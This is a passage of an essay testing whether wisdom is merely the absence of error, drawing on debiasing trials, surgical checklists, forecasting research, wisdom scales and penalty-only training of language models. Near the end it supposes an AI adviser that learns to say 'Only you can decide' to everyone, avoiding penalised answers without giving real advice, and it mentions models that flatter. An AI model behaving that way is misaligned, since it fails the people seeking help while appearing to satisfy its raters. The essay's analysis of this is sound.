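The most recent review of such training is less encouraging than the Pittsburgh experiments. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. In the 41 trials whose results could be combined, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students, where 50% would mean no effect.

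The figure of 0.26 is not directly comparable with the game's 1.11, because Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores. But 0.26 is the better guide to what training usually achieves, since it comes from comparisons with people who weren't trained. It may still be too high, because Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having a high or unclear risk of bias in its methods and found some risk that disappointing trials had gone unpublished. Some biases, including judging by what looks typical, seemed hard to reduce at all. The reviewers also say it is still unclear whether the benefits extend to decisions outside the classroom.

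Much longer training may do more. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, report on a semester-long class that taught students rules of good reasoning and had them practise recognising situations in which they would probably forget to apply them. Compared with students in other philosophy classes, these students showed smaller biases on every rule except the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black becomes more likely after a run of reds. Where the class worked, the effects were above 0.8 and lasted up to 16 months. If students picked their own classes, some of the difference could reflect who signs up for critical thinking. A semester is also a lot of time, so a result like this supports the view that people can learn to avoid known errors more than the view that doing so is cheap.

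Training also seems to work on professionals. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*, tested most of the national risk analysts in one European country, along with a matched group of master's students. The analysts, who help their government judge the danger of events such as wars and pandemics, showed less confirmation bias than the students before the training. A single session reduced it in both groups. However, the trial measured bias rather than forecast accuracy, and less biased analysts may not make more accurate forecasts.

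### Checklists in surgery

A checklist only requires people to stop and look, whereas training is meant to change how they think. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, split among three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms the patient's identity and where the surgeon will cut, asks about allergies, checks that the patient has had any antibiotics they need, and counts the instruments at the end. Nearly every item guards against a mistake that surgeons have described many times.

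*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) followed about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to New Delhi. About half had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist, and half after. Complications fell by more than a third and deaths by almost half.

Urbach and colleagues looked for the same benefit across a whole health system. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) covers 101 hospitals that adopted checklists around the time the province made them report checklist use publicly. The researchers compared operations from the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with those from a three-month period afterwards, more than 200,000 in total, and found almost no change.

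A randomised trial from Norway supports the results from the eight hospitals. For *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one after another in random order. They could then compare each specialty's later operations with its own earlier ones and with those of specialties still waiting for the checklist. Across about 4,500 operations, complications fell sharply. Deaths also fell, but by an amount that chance could explain.

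| Study | Complications without the checklist | Complications with it | Deaths without it | Deaths with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haynes and colleagues, eight cities | 11.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 19.9% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the results in Ontario and those in the eight hospitals. The Ontario figures are consistent with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with a reduction of almost half.

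The design of the studies may explain part of the difference. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so anything else that improved over the same months would look like an effect of the checklist. The staff also knew that researchers were watching. The size of the fall in complications is another reason to suspect that the checklist wasn't the only cause. The share of patients who received all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked rose from about 34% to 57%. Even if the extra 23% of patients had avoided every complication they would have had at the original rate of 11%, the overall rate would have fallen by only 2.5 percentage points. It fell by 4. Patients who received five steps instead of three would also have benefited, so this doesn't prove that another cause was at work. But the checklist would have had to be remarkably effective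 to cause the whole fall through those six steps.

The Ontario design had the opposite weakness. Three months may be too short for a surgical team to change its habits, and hospital records miss some complications that an observer would notice. Patients there also had far fewer complications to begin with, so *q* in the cost formula was lower and even a perfect check would have found less.

The other explanation is that surgical teams weren't really using the checklist. Lucian Leape, a surgeon known for his work on patient safety, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial about the study, that this was probably why it failed. Ontario's hospitals reported using it almost all the time, but they were reporting on themselves, and a nurse can tick 19 boxes without the surgeon taking part. Leape may well be right, but if every failure is blamed on poor use, no result could ever count against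 the checklist. Testing his explanation would require a measure of use that doesn't rely on the hospitals' own reports.

The Norwegian trial does the most to answer the doubts about design, because it introduced the checklist to specialties in random order, which makes it unlikely that some other improvement coincided with the checklist in each one. Some doubts remain, since the trial had only five groups to randomise and staff knew when they had started using the checklist. On balance, the checklist probably prevents complications when a team takes it seriously, but a government that orders hospitals to use it may see very little improvement.

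### Imagining that the plan has failed

Unlike a checklist, Klein's *premortem* doesn't require anyone to have listed the errors beforehand. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that it has already failed badly, and everyone writes down why. The idea is that people who wouldn't criticise a popular plan will readily explain an imagined failure.

The experiment that people usually cite for the premortem comes from *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. They asked people to explain events that had supposedly happened or that might happen. People who treated the outcome as certain gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, than people who treated it as a possibility. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. Klein's 2007 article *Performing a Project Premortem* describes the finding as a 30% improvement in people's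 ability to identify reasons *correctly*. But the researchers counted and classified the reasons without checking whether they were correct, and people can think of more ways to fail without becoming more likely to succeed.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, some criticised the plan in other ways, such as listing its pros and cons, and a control group did neither. Confidence in the plan fell furthest among those who did the premortem. That is useful if they had been too confident, but it could also lead people to abandon a good plan. Neither experiment measured whether anyone made better decisions afterwards. The premortem may still be worth ten minutes of a meeting, but the reasons for using it are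 common sense and the experience of people who use it.

### How forecasters improved

Trials of training and checklists show whether people made fewer mistakes, but not how much more they would have gained by learning something new. Forecasting offers the best chance to compare the benefits of avoiding mistakes and learning something new, because every forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, and researchers can use a statistical model to work out why one group did better than another. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built such a model in *Bias, Information, Noise*.

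They illustrate it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. If she knows nothing else, she should say 25%. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36%, which is an example of *bias* because the mistake pushes her forecasts in one direction. If she learns the result of the first toss, she will say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. She now has *information*, because her forecasts vary with the outcome. If she mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first, she will also say 50% half the time and 0% the other half. This variation is called *noise* because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

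Nobody can separate bias, information and noise in a single forecast, but they affect forecasts differently over many questions. Bias shifts the average forecast away from how often such events happen. Information makes forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes, and noise makes them vary in ways unrelated to the outcomes. The model estimates all three for two groups at once. It then replaces one group's level of bias, noise or information with the other's, one at a time, and calculates how much the expected *Brier score* improves. This score is based on the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The benefit of removing noise depends on how much bias and information there is, so the researchers make the three replacements in all six possible orders and average the results.

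Their data come from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events between 2011 and 2015 for the same American agency that paid for the video games. A typical question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of the year. The project randomly assigned some people a tutorial, which told them to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for biases such as overconfidence. It randomly assigned some to teams that could argue about their forecasts online. Each year it also picked the best 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. The table shows how much of the comparison group's Brier score each kind of improvement removed, for forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. The last column is calculated from the other three.

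| Comparison | Less bias | Less noise | More information | Information's share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, for individuals | 0.8% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Training, for teams | 0.9% | 10.0% | 1.3% | 11% |
| Teams instead of individuals, untrained | 3.7% | 8.3% | 2.0% | 14% |
| Teams instead of individuals, trained | 6.0% | 8.1% | 3.8% | 21% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0% | 16.9% | 6.4% | 19% |
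| Superforecasters instead of untrained individuals | 15.0% | 23.5% | 8.1% | 17% |

In every comparison, at least 79% of the improvement came from less error, and the rest came from more information. Even the superforecasters owed more to steadiness than to knowing things that others had missed, which surprised some of the people who had studied them for years. Satopää and colleagues also calculate that, starting from the ordinary forecasters, eliminating noise would remove about half of the Brier score, while eliminating bias and supplying all the missing information would each remove roughly a quarter. More information could therefore have improved the forecasts more than it did with these methods.

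The tutorial warned people about specific biases but hardly reduced bias at all. It worked almost entirely by making forecasts less erratic, which its designers hadn't set out to do. This is the most direct evidence there is for something like the priority claim, but it is about error in general, while the claim is about *known* errors. Such noise is hard to count as a known error, because a woman who says 60% on Monday and 45% on Thursday, with no news in between, hasn't obviously made a mistake on either day.

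However, some of what the model counts as noise is overconfidence, one of the best-known errors and one the tutorial covered. Random scatter pushes forecasts too close to 0% or 100%, so the model classes overconfidence as noise and uses "bias" only for estimates that are consistently too high or too low. The figures don't show how much of the noise was overconfidence.

"Information" also has a narrow meaning, covering only what a forecaster knows about the event, such as the state of Serbia's negotiations. A forecaster who learns to check how often countries become candidates in a given year has gained a skill, but if that makes his forecasts steadier, it appears in the model as less noise. People often reduce their errors by learning something, so the table doesn't show that they improved by subtraction alone.

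Another reason for caution is that the project didn't choose superforecasters at random. Nobody with very erratic forecasts could have qualified, so low noise was partly a condition of entry. The noise term could also include patterns that the model fails to describe, although the model recovered the right values well in simulations. Finally, somebody else wrote all the questions, so forecasters never had to notice that a different question mattered more. A wise person may have the greatest advantage in noticing this.

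People can reduce noise without finding it, which is useful to anyone who wants an easy improvement. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, report that simply averaging several people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Suppose a couple are planning a new kitchen that will really cost £20,000. He guesses £15,000 and she guesses £23,000, so their average is only £1,000 out. Neither had to discover what was wrong with their own guess. But if they both forgot the tax, their average will leave it out too, and averaging gives them no new information about what is behind the wall. More elaborate methods, such as prediction markets, also reduce bias and draw out information.

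### What one improvement costs

None of these trials was designed to measure the cost of a better decision. Morewedge and colleagues say that games and videos are expensive to make but cost very little for each additional person. This is plausible, but they give no figures. Satopää and colleagues suggest that noise may be the easiest error to correct and that organisations wanting value for money should consider tackling it, but they didn't compare the costs of the tutorial, the teams and the search for superforecasters.

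The Paris students played for 80 to 100 minutes, and 13.4 more in every hundred made the right choice. That is roughly one additional good decision in the case for every seven and a half students, or 11 hours of their time. The confidence interval runs from about 6 hours to about 90. The training is well worth the time if it also improves their other decisions for months afterwards, but if it helps only with problems like the racing case, most people could use the time better.

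The same calculation for surgery shows how much the time needed to prevent one complication depends on the setting. Suppose the checklist takes an operating team three minutes in each setting. In Norway, the team would prevent one complication for every 12 operations, which means 36 minutes spent on the checklist. In the eight hospitals, it would take 25 operations and 75 minutes. In Ontario, taking the tiny fall at face value, it would take 2,500 operations and 125 hours, about 200 times as long as in Norway, and the true benefit may have been zero.

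To test the priority claim, a trial would also need a comparison group that spends the same time on something else. For example, researchers could randomly assign first-time home buyers to spend an hour learning about either common mistakes at auctions or local prices and schools, then ask both groups a few years later how they like their houses. The trials described here mostly compared avoiding errors with doing nothing extra, or one way of avoiding errors with another, so they show that time spent on known errors can be worthwhile, but not whether it is the best use of that time.

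## Measuring people's wisdom by their mistakes

The trials of training and checklists measured how many mistakes people made, but not whether those who made fewer were wiser. Psychologists have separate tests for wisdom and for errors of judgement, so we can roughly test the reduction claim. If it is true, ranking people from fewest errors to most should give nearly the same order as ranking them from wisest to least wise.

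Psychologists express agreement between two tests as a correlation, *r*. It is 0 when the scores are unrelated, 1 when they rise together perfectly, and negative when one falls as the other rises. If scores follow bell curves, two tests with a correlation of 0.9 will put two randomly chosen people in the same order 86% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, they will do so 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

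### How psychologists score wisdom

The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, which the sociologist Monika Ardelt published in 2003, is the test closest in spirit to the claim that wisdom is only the absence of unwisdom. People say how far they agree with 39 statements, many of which describe unwise attitudes, such as "You can classify almost all people as either honest or crooked." Researchers score these statements in reverse, so people earn marks by rejecting them. *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) compares this scale with three other tests. By its description, at least 27 of the 39 statements are scored in reverse: all 14 about thinking, ten of the 13 about feelings towards others and at least three of the 12 about reflection.

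A person can therefore do very well on this scale just by rejecting foolish statements. Someone who firmly rejects those 27 statements and gives the middle answer to the other 12 will score about 4.35 out of 5. Glück and colleagues gave the scale to 47 Austrians whom other people had nominated as particularly wise, and they averaged only 3.82.

But rejecting an unwise statement may not be the same as accepting a wise one. As Glück and colleagues point out, someone might reject "Things often go wrong for me by no fault of my own" because he believes that nothing ever goes wrong for him. They also found that the 13 statements about other people seemed to fall into three groups: contempt for people, indifference to their problems, and warmth towards them. If so, someone can be free of contempt and indifference without being especially warm, which is the same kind of gap between unwise and wise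 as in the bus driver example.

The wording may explain some of this, though. Brienza, Kung and colleagues found in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* (2018) that negatively worded statements tended to group together regardless of their topic, and they dropped those statements from their own scale.

The *Berlin Wisdom Paradigm* assesses how people think through somebody else's problem, rather than what they say about themselves. Participants think aloud about, for example, what a person could do who realises he hasn't achieved what he once wanted. Trained raters then score the answer on five criteria: knowledge of human life, knowledge of ways to handle its problems, attention to the person's age and circumstances, acceptance that people have different values, and awareness of uncertainty.

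In *Can we measure practical wisdom?* (2020), Swartwood quotes a highly rated answer to a problem about a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. The speaker says that this is usually a bad idea, but that the girl might have a terminal illness, have just lost her parents, or live in another culture or period. The speaker adds that one should think about how to talk to her and what state she is in. Someone who said only "She should wait" would probably be giving sound advice, but the raters would have little to mark, so avoiding foolish statements isn't enough to get a high score on this test.

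Brienza and colleagues combine the two approaches in the *Situated Wise Reasoning Scale*. Participants recall a recent conflict with a friend or colleague and describe where they were and what they thought and felt. They then rate how much they did each of 21 things at the time, such as "Put myself in the other person's shoes" or "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect". Several of these are good ways to catch a mistake, but people score points for doing them whether or not they catch one, so a woman who tried hard to see a swindler's point of view and then offered him a compromise could score very highly.

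These tests reflect what most researchers now mean by wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) says the main theories converge on sensitivity to context, intellectual humility, balancing interests and combining different perspectives. It distinguishes these skills from checking one's memory or reasoning on problems with clear right answers. Tests of error mostly involve that kind of checking, so most wisdom researchers would not expect the two rankings to match.

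### How psychologists count mistakes

A lack of errors means little if a person has had no chance to make them, so researchers who study errors have to create chances. MITRE's *The Assessment of Biases in Cognition* describes a 45-to-60-minute online test whose tasks give people opportunities to show particular biases. Its designers wrote three equivalent versions so that they could test people before and after training without repeating questions.

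Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tested a broader set of skills in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007). In one task of their Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, people judge the same option twice under different descriptions, and lose marks if the wording changes their answer. Another tests whether they carry on with something only because they have already paid for it. In a third, they answer true-or-false questions and say how sure they are of each answer. They score best when their average confidence matches the share they get right.

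The third task has the same weakness as the accuracy theory of wisdom. A woman who knows nothing about the subjects could toss a coin for every answer, say each time that she is 50% sure, and get nearly full marks. The whole battery is harder to pass this way because it also includes tasks that require skill, such as applying a given rule to choose between products.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that intelligence tests miss much of what makes people rational. He coined the word *dysrationalia* for irrationality in people who are intelligent enough to do better. With Richard West and Maggie Toplak, he published a large battery of tests in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). Some of the problems have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known of these, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs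 ten cents, but it costs five. The battery also measures superstition and belief in conspiracy theories. People with higher intelligence do better on many of the tasks, so a low score isn't always a sign of folly.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also examined whether people who do well on such tests make fewer mistakes in life. Their Decision Outcome Inventory lists bad outcomes a person may have had in recent years, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy, and gives more weight to the rarer ones. It partly adjusts for opportunity, so someone who has never rented a film gets no credit for avoiding the mistake of returning one unwatched. People who did better on the competence battery reported fewer bad outcomes, with a correlation of about 0.3. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and background.

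This gives the priority claim some support, because it suggests that the errors in these tests are related to errors that matter. But the inventory counts outcomes, and someone who went bankrupt may just have been unlucky. It also leaves out the good things a person missed, so the pensioner in the rented room would score extremely well.

### How far the rankings agree

Scores on the different wisdom tests correlate surprisingly weakly. Glück and colleagues gave 170 people Ardelt's scale, the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, which includes statements such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life", and the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory, which includes "My peace of mind is not easily upset". They also scored the Berlin task for 94 of these people. The last column of the table is calculated from the correlation, as in the earlier examples.

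| Wisdom tests compared | Correlation | How often they agree on which of two people is wiser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin task and Self-Assessed scale | 0.23 | 57% |
| Berlin task and Ardelt's scale | 0.25 | 58% |
| Self-Assessed scale and Ardelt's scale | 0.26 | 58% |
| Berlin task and Self-Transcendence inventory | 0.30 | 60% |
| Self-Assessed scale and Self-Transcendence inventory | 0.50 | 67% |
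| Ardelt's scale and Self-Transcendence inventory | 0.58 | 70% |

This makes the reduction claim hard to test, because there is no agreed ranking of people by wisdom to compare with a ranking by errors. If two wisdom tests each correlated at 0.9 with a count of errors, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.62. No pair in the table reaches that, so a count of errors could correlate that strongly with at most one of these four tests. A defender of the reduction claim could say the other three are bad tests of wisdom.

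Brienza and colleagues come closest to testing the claim, because they measured wise reasoning and two biases in the same people. One was the bias blind spot, the belief that one is less biased than other people. Its correlation with wise reasoning was −0.01 among about 700 people. To measure the other bias, the researchers asked participants to read four short stories and explain why someone had behaved in a certain way. They counted an explanation as biased if it mentioned only the person's character or only the situation. People who reported wiser reasoning gave slightly fewer biased explanations, with a correlation of −0.11.

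Brienza and colleagues present their scale's independence from bias as one of its strengths. They are right about one kind of bias, the habit of giving flattering answers about oneself, because a good scale shouldn't reward it. But their article starts from the idea that wisdom involves unbiased reasoning. If it does, people who reason wisely should have smaller blind spots than others, but the people who scored high on the scale had blind spots of about the same size.

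The result is still weak evidence against the reduction claim. It covers only two of the many ways people are unwise, and it is debatable whether both measures detect errors. For example, a woman who correctly says she is less self-serving than the average American would be scored as having a blind spot.

People who *described themselves* as wise tended to have larger blind spots. This was true for all three self-report questionnaires in the table, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.25. Higher scorers were also more likely to agree with statements such as "I never regret my decisions", which researchers use to detect self-deception. The link with self-deception was strongest for Ardelt's scale, at 0.36, even though it includes reverse-scored statements to discourage flattering answers. Self-reports are therefore a poor way to find out which follies people avoid.

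### What unreliable tests can explain

Chance affects every test score, which makes correlations between tests look weaker than they are. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. To estimate the correlation without the effect of chance, we divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities.

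In the Austrian study, the Self-Assessed scale had a reliability of 0.90 and Ardelt's scale 0.86, judging by how consistently people answered each scale's statements. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation between the scales only from 0.26 to 0.30. For the true correlation to be 0.9, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.29.

But a person can give consistent answers on one day and quite different ones later. When Brienza and colleagues retested about 40 people on each questionnaire after at least two years, the correlation between their earlier and later scores was 0.53 for the Self-Assessed scale and 0.42 for Ardelt's. If we use these figures as the reliabilities, the corrected correlation rises to 0.55. That is probably too high, because some people do become wiser or more foolish in two years. Even at 0.55, the two tests would rank two people in the same order only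 69% of the time.

The same correction raises the correlation between wise reasoning and biased explanations only from 0.11 to about 0.15. The correlation with the blind spot is almost zero, and the correction leaves it close to zero unless the reliabilities are tiny.

Wise reasoning also varies between occasions. People reported reasoning more wisely about conflicts with friends than about conflicts at work, and their scores two years apart had a correlation of only 0.48. A person's rank therefore depends partly on which conflict they recall. If scores from four occasions all correlated with one another at 0.48, their average would have a reliability of about 0.79. Ranking people by wisdom should therefore involve asking about several conflicts, and the same is probably true of ranking them by folly.

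### Whom people call wise and what they call stupid

Since the wisdom tests disagree, it is useful to compare them with judgments from outside psychology. The Austrian study included 47 people whom acquaintances had nominated as particularly wise, in response to newspaper and radio appeals. These nominees scored higher than the other participants on all four tests. A randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen other participant about 65% of the time on Ardelt's scale and on the Berlin task, and about 74% of the time on the Self-Transcendence inventory.

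Ardelt's scale, which consists mostly of unwise statements to reject, picked out people nominated as wise about as well as the Berlin task, which requires people to produce wise answers. The scale also takes far less work to score. This mildly supports the claim that wisdom is only the absence of unwisdom. But the nominees were also better educated, and Glück and colleagues warn that some nominators hardly knew them. The Berlin result weakened when the researchers took education and vocabulary into account, while the result for Ardelt's scale barely changed.

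When people describe wisdom, they mostly name things that a person has. Brienza and colleagues mention rationality, leadership and knowledge gained from traumatic experience. Glück and colleagues say that lay descriptions typically include concern for others, although people disagree about how important it is.

People do not use "stupid" simply as the opposite of "wise". For *What Is Stupid?* (2015), Balazs Aczel, Bence Palfi and Zoltan Kekecs collected stories of stupid actions and asked people to rate them. The actions fell into three main types: overestimating one's abilities, failing to pay attention, and losing control of oneself. A modest, attentive and self-controlled accountant avoids all three, but these qualities alone would not lead her friends to ask her for advice about their marriages. Stupidity is only loosely comparable to unwisdom, because "stupid" also covers slips such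 as leaving the keys in the car, which few people would call unwise.

The psychologist Robert Sternberg listed errors that are closer to folly in the ordinary sense. In *Smart People Are Not Stupid, But They Sure Can Be Foolish* (2002), he argued that clever people are prone to particular fallacies *because* they are clever. They may think that only their own interests matter, that they know everything, that they can do whatever they want, or that they will get away with it. He later added unrealistic optimism. A surgeon who has been right for thirty years might put her savings into a restaurant without asking anyone who has run one, because she has learned from her success to trust her judgement even in areas where it is no good.

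Sternberg thinks that wisdom balances a person's own interests with those of other people and the wider world, over both the short and the long term, and that foolishness is a failure of that balance. This supports the reduction claim less than it first seems to. Balance does seem like straightness in a stick, since a thing is balanced if it isn't unbalanced, but nobody can tell that the surgeon has neglected her family's interests without some idea of what they are and how much they matter. In a passage that Brienza and colleagues quote, Sternberg also says that "information processing in and of itself is not wise or unwise", and that its wisdom depends on how well it fits the context. Counting follies from a fixed list could therefore mislead, because the confidence that ruins the surgeon's restaurant may save her patients.

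Makers of wisdom tests face the same problem when they decide which statements to score in reverse. On the San Diego Wisdom Scale, described in *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)*, people lose marks for agreeing that "I have trouble making decisions". That is fair when the decisions are trivial, but a judge who finds it hard to take a child away from its mother may be wiser than a colleague who finds it easy.

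### Whether anyone can measure practical wisdom

Swartwood thinks that none of the prominent tests measures practical wisdom as philosophers understand it, which he describes as the understanding that lets a person make reliably excellent decisions about how to live. He starts with chess, where researchers know that choosing the best move in a given position is a better test of expertise than remembering positions, because they can check both against who wins. If people instead played a game with the same pieces but won by having the most coherent and beautiful strategy, and they disagreed about which strategies those were, nobody could show that a test of skill at the game was any good.

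Sensible-looking criteria can fail to identify good teachers. In a large American study, trained raters watched videos of lessons and marked teachers on good practices such as giving useful feedback and managing behaviour. Their marks did not correlate significantly with how much the pupils learned. Swartwood thinks the Berlin raters are in a similar position, since a clever student of anthropology could give the answer about the 15-year-old girl and still make bad decisions. Two people could also give identical answers on Ardelt's scale and make very different choices in the same situation. At best, he says, the tests measure things that a wise person needs but that many unwise people also have, just as bad chess players know the rules as well as good ones do.

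Swartwood also argues that nobody can write down a simple standard of success for decisions about life. In one of his examples, a man named Xiong cares for a relative with schizophrenia who takes his medication only if Xiong lies about what it is. The right choice depends on honesty, compassion and respect for the relative's wishes, and there is no simple rule for balancing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Swartwood also holds that empirical research alone can't give an adequate account of wisdom, because wisdom is an ideal of how people ought to be. He thinks psychologists and philosophers should keep working together on wisdom but stop expecting to measure it.

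One reply is that people with different standards, like the hedonist and the Stoic, often reject the same decision. Reasonable people will disagree about whether Xiong should lie, but hardly any of them would tell him to throw the medication away and stop visiting. Swartwood himself accepts that some decisions are fairly easy, such as whether to yell at a partner who calmly raises a worry about money. Researchers could collect many decisions like these, identify the options that people with very different values all reject, and record how often a person chooses them. They could use this to check whether someone decided badly, but not to judge which of the other options is wise.

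People differ in how often they make terrible decisions. Swartwood could answer that avoiding them is like knowing the rules of chess, because ordinary people manage it too, but this comparison understates the differences. Nearly everyone who plays chess knows how the pieces move, but weaker players leave pieces unprotected far more often than stronger ones, so counting these blunders would help a lot in predicting who will win. Counting serious follies could likewise separate people who often ruin things from people who seldom do. It would be much less useful for telling a wise person from an ordinary sensible one, because neither would choose many of the terrible options.

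## Building a wiser AI system by removing unwise behaviour

A company that wants its AI system to give wiser advice can find the system's unwise habits and train them out, or it can try to teach good judgement directly. Removing bad habits may take less effort in a machine than in a person. A man who learns that he flatters his boss still has to catch himself every time he does it. If a company trains flattery out of a language model, every later conversation with that model benefits, so the effort is spread over millions of decisions.

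### Training that only penalises mistakes

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers often improve a model by giving it problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program compares its final answers with the correct one. Training then makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely.

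In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models only with rewards for right answers and others only with penalties for wrong ones.

Suppose a model has to find the price of a £50 coat after a 20% discount and, for simplicity, has only four options for its first step. The table shows how one penalty or one reward would change the probability of each option. The adjustment is much larger than real training makes at once.

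| First step | Before | After a penalty for subtracting 20 | After a reward for multiplying by 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract 20 from 50 (wrong) | 50% | 41% | 43% |
| Multiply 50 by 0.8 (right) | 30% | 36% | 37% |
| Find a fifth of 50 and subtract it (right) | 19% | 22% | 18% |
| Write a recipe for soup | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The model gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If it took an option with probability *p*, a penalty lowers that option's score in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) and raises the score of every other option in proportion to *ps*, where *s* is the other option's probability. The recipe for soup has a tiny *s*, so it gains almost nothing, and most of the freed probability goes to steps that already had high probability. A reward reverses the signs, so rewarding multiplication by 0.8 makes that step more likely and every other option less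 likely, including the other correct method.

Penalties also do little damage to what the model already does well. A penalty falls on every word of a wrong answer, including the good ones, but its effect on each word scales with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. This is about 0.01 for a word at 99% and 0.25 for a word at 50%, so near-certain words hardly change. Penalties for a mistake end once the model stops making it.

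Zhu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection. They tested the models on other problems from MATH and on two American competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. They measured the percentage of problems that each model solved in a single attempt and the percentage that it solved at least once in many attempts. The second measure shows how wide a range of good solutions the model can still find. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

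| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| PPO, a standard method that uses both | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
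| Penalties, with rewards at a tenth of full weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On single attempts at MATH, penalties alone raised the score by 12.5 points, compared with 13.4 for the best methods. Rewards alone did about as well on single attempts, but after 256 attempts the rewarded model had solved fewer problems than the untrained one on all three tests. It had become very likely to repeat the solutions that had earned rewards, and less likely to produce others that would also have worked. Some of these differences are small. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the penalised model solved two more than the untrained one after 256 attempts.

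Most of the trials with people had no comparison group that spent the same time learning something other than how to avoid errors. This experiment has something close to one, because the penalised and rewarded models practised on the same problems. The penalised models did slightly better overall than the rewarded ones, and models trained with penalties and a few rewards did a little better still.

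Qwen3-4B can either reason at length before it answers or answer quickly. After penalty-only training, it solved 94.0% of the MATH problems in a single quick attempt, almost matching the 94.5% it achieved before this training when reasoning at length. Training with rewards alone did not improve the quick answers. The model evidently already had the ability, and its errors were preventing it from answering correctly. This is the best support so far for the reply that a person who loses their false views may be left with the true ones.

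It also shows the limit of that reply. On MATH, the penalised Qwen2.5 model solved 96.9% of problems when given 256 attempts at each, the same share as before training. Training had made it more likely to solve them on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues say that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge and don't introduce entirely new behaviour. They also found that performance fell after hundreds of steps of penalty-only training, but not when they added the small rewards. Both models belong to a family known for strong reasoning, so penalties may help less with a model that has less ability to begin with.

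### Why mathematics is an easy case

In these experiments every answer is either right or wrong, so a model that stops giving wrong answers must be giving right ones. But some advice is neither wise nor unwise, so a model that stops giving unwise advice doesn't necessarily give wise advice.

Suppose a company trains an AI adviser for widows using only penalties. Raters penalise it for telling a woman to sell her house in the first month or to lend money to her nephew. These answers become less likely, and whatever else the model was already likely to write becomes more likely, which might be "Only you can decide what is right for you." Raters have no reason to penalise that sentence, so the model may end up writing it to everyone, avoiding the penalised mistakes without giving any advice.

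Mathematical training avoids this problem because the program scores silence as a wrong answer. In the earlier formula for when to answer, the deduction for silence (*m*) then equals the deduction for an error (*k*), so the threshold falls to zero and guessing is always better than silence. This scoring is harmless in a practice problem but would be dangerous in an adviser who identifies mushrooms. Someone has to decide how bad silence is in each case, and doing so is part of good judgement.

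Checking also takes unusually little work. A program can mark eight attempts at each of 7,500 problems, or 60,000 answers, in one pass without a person reading any of them. But a company might have to wait five years to find out whether a widow was right to keep her house, and her children might still disagree about it.

### Ten failures that researchers could already measure

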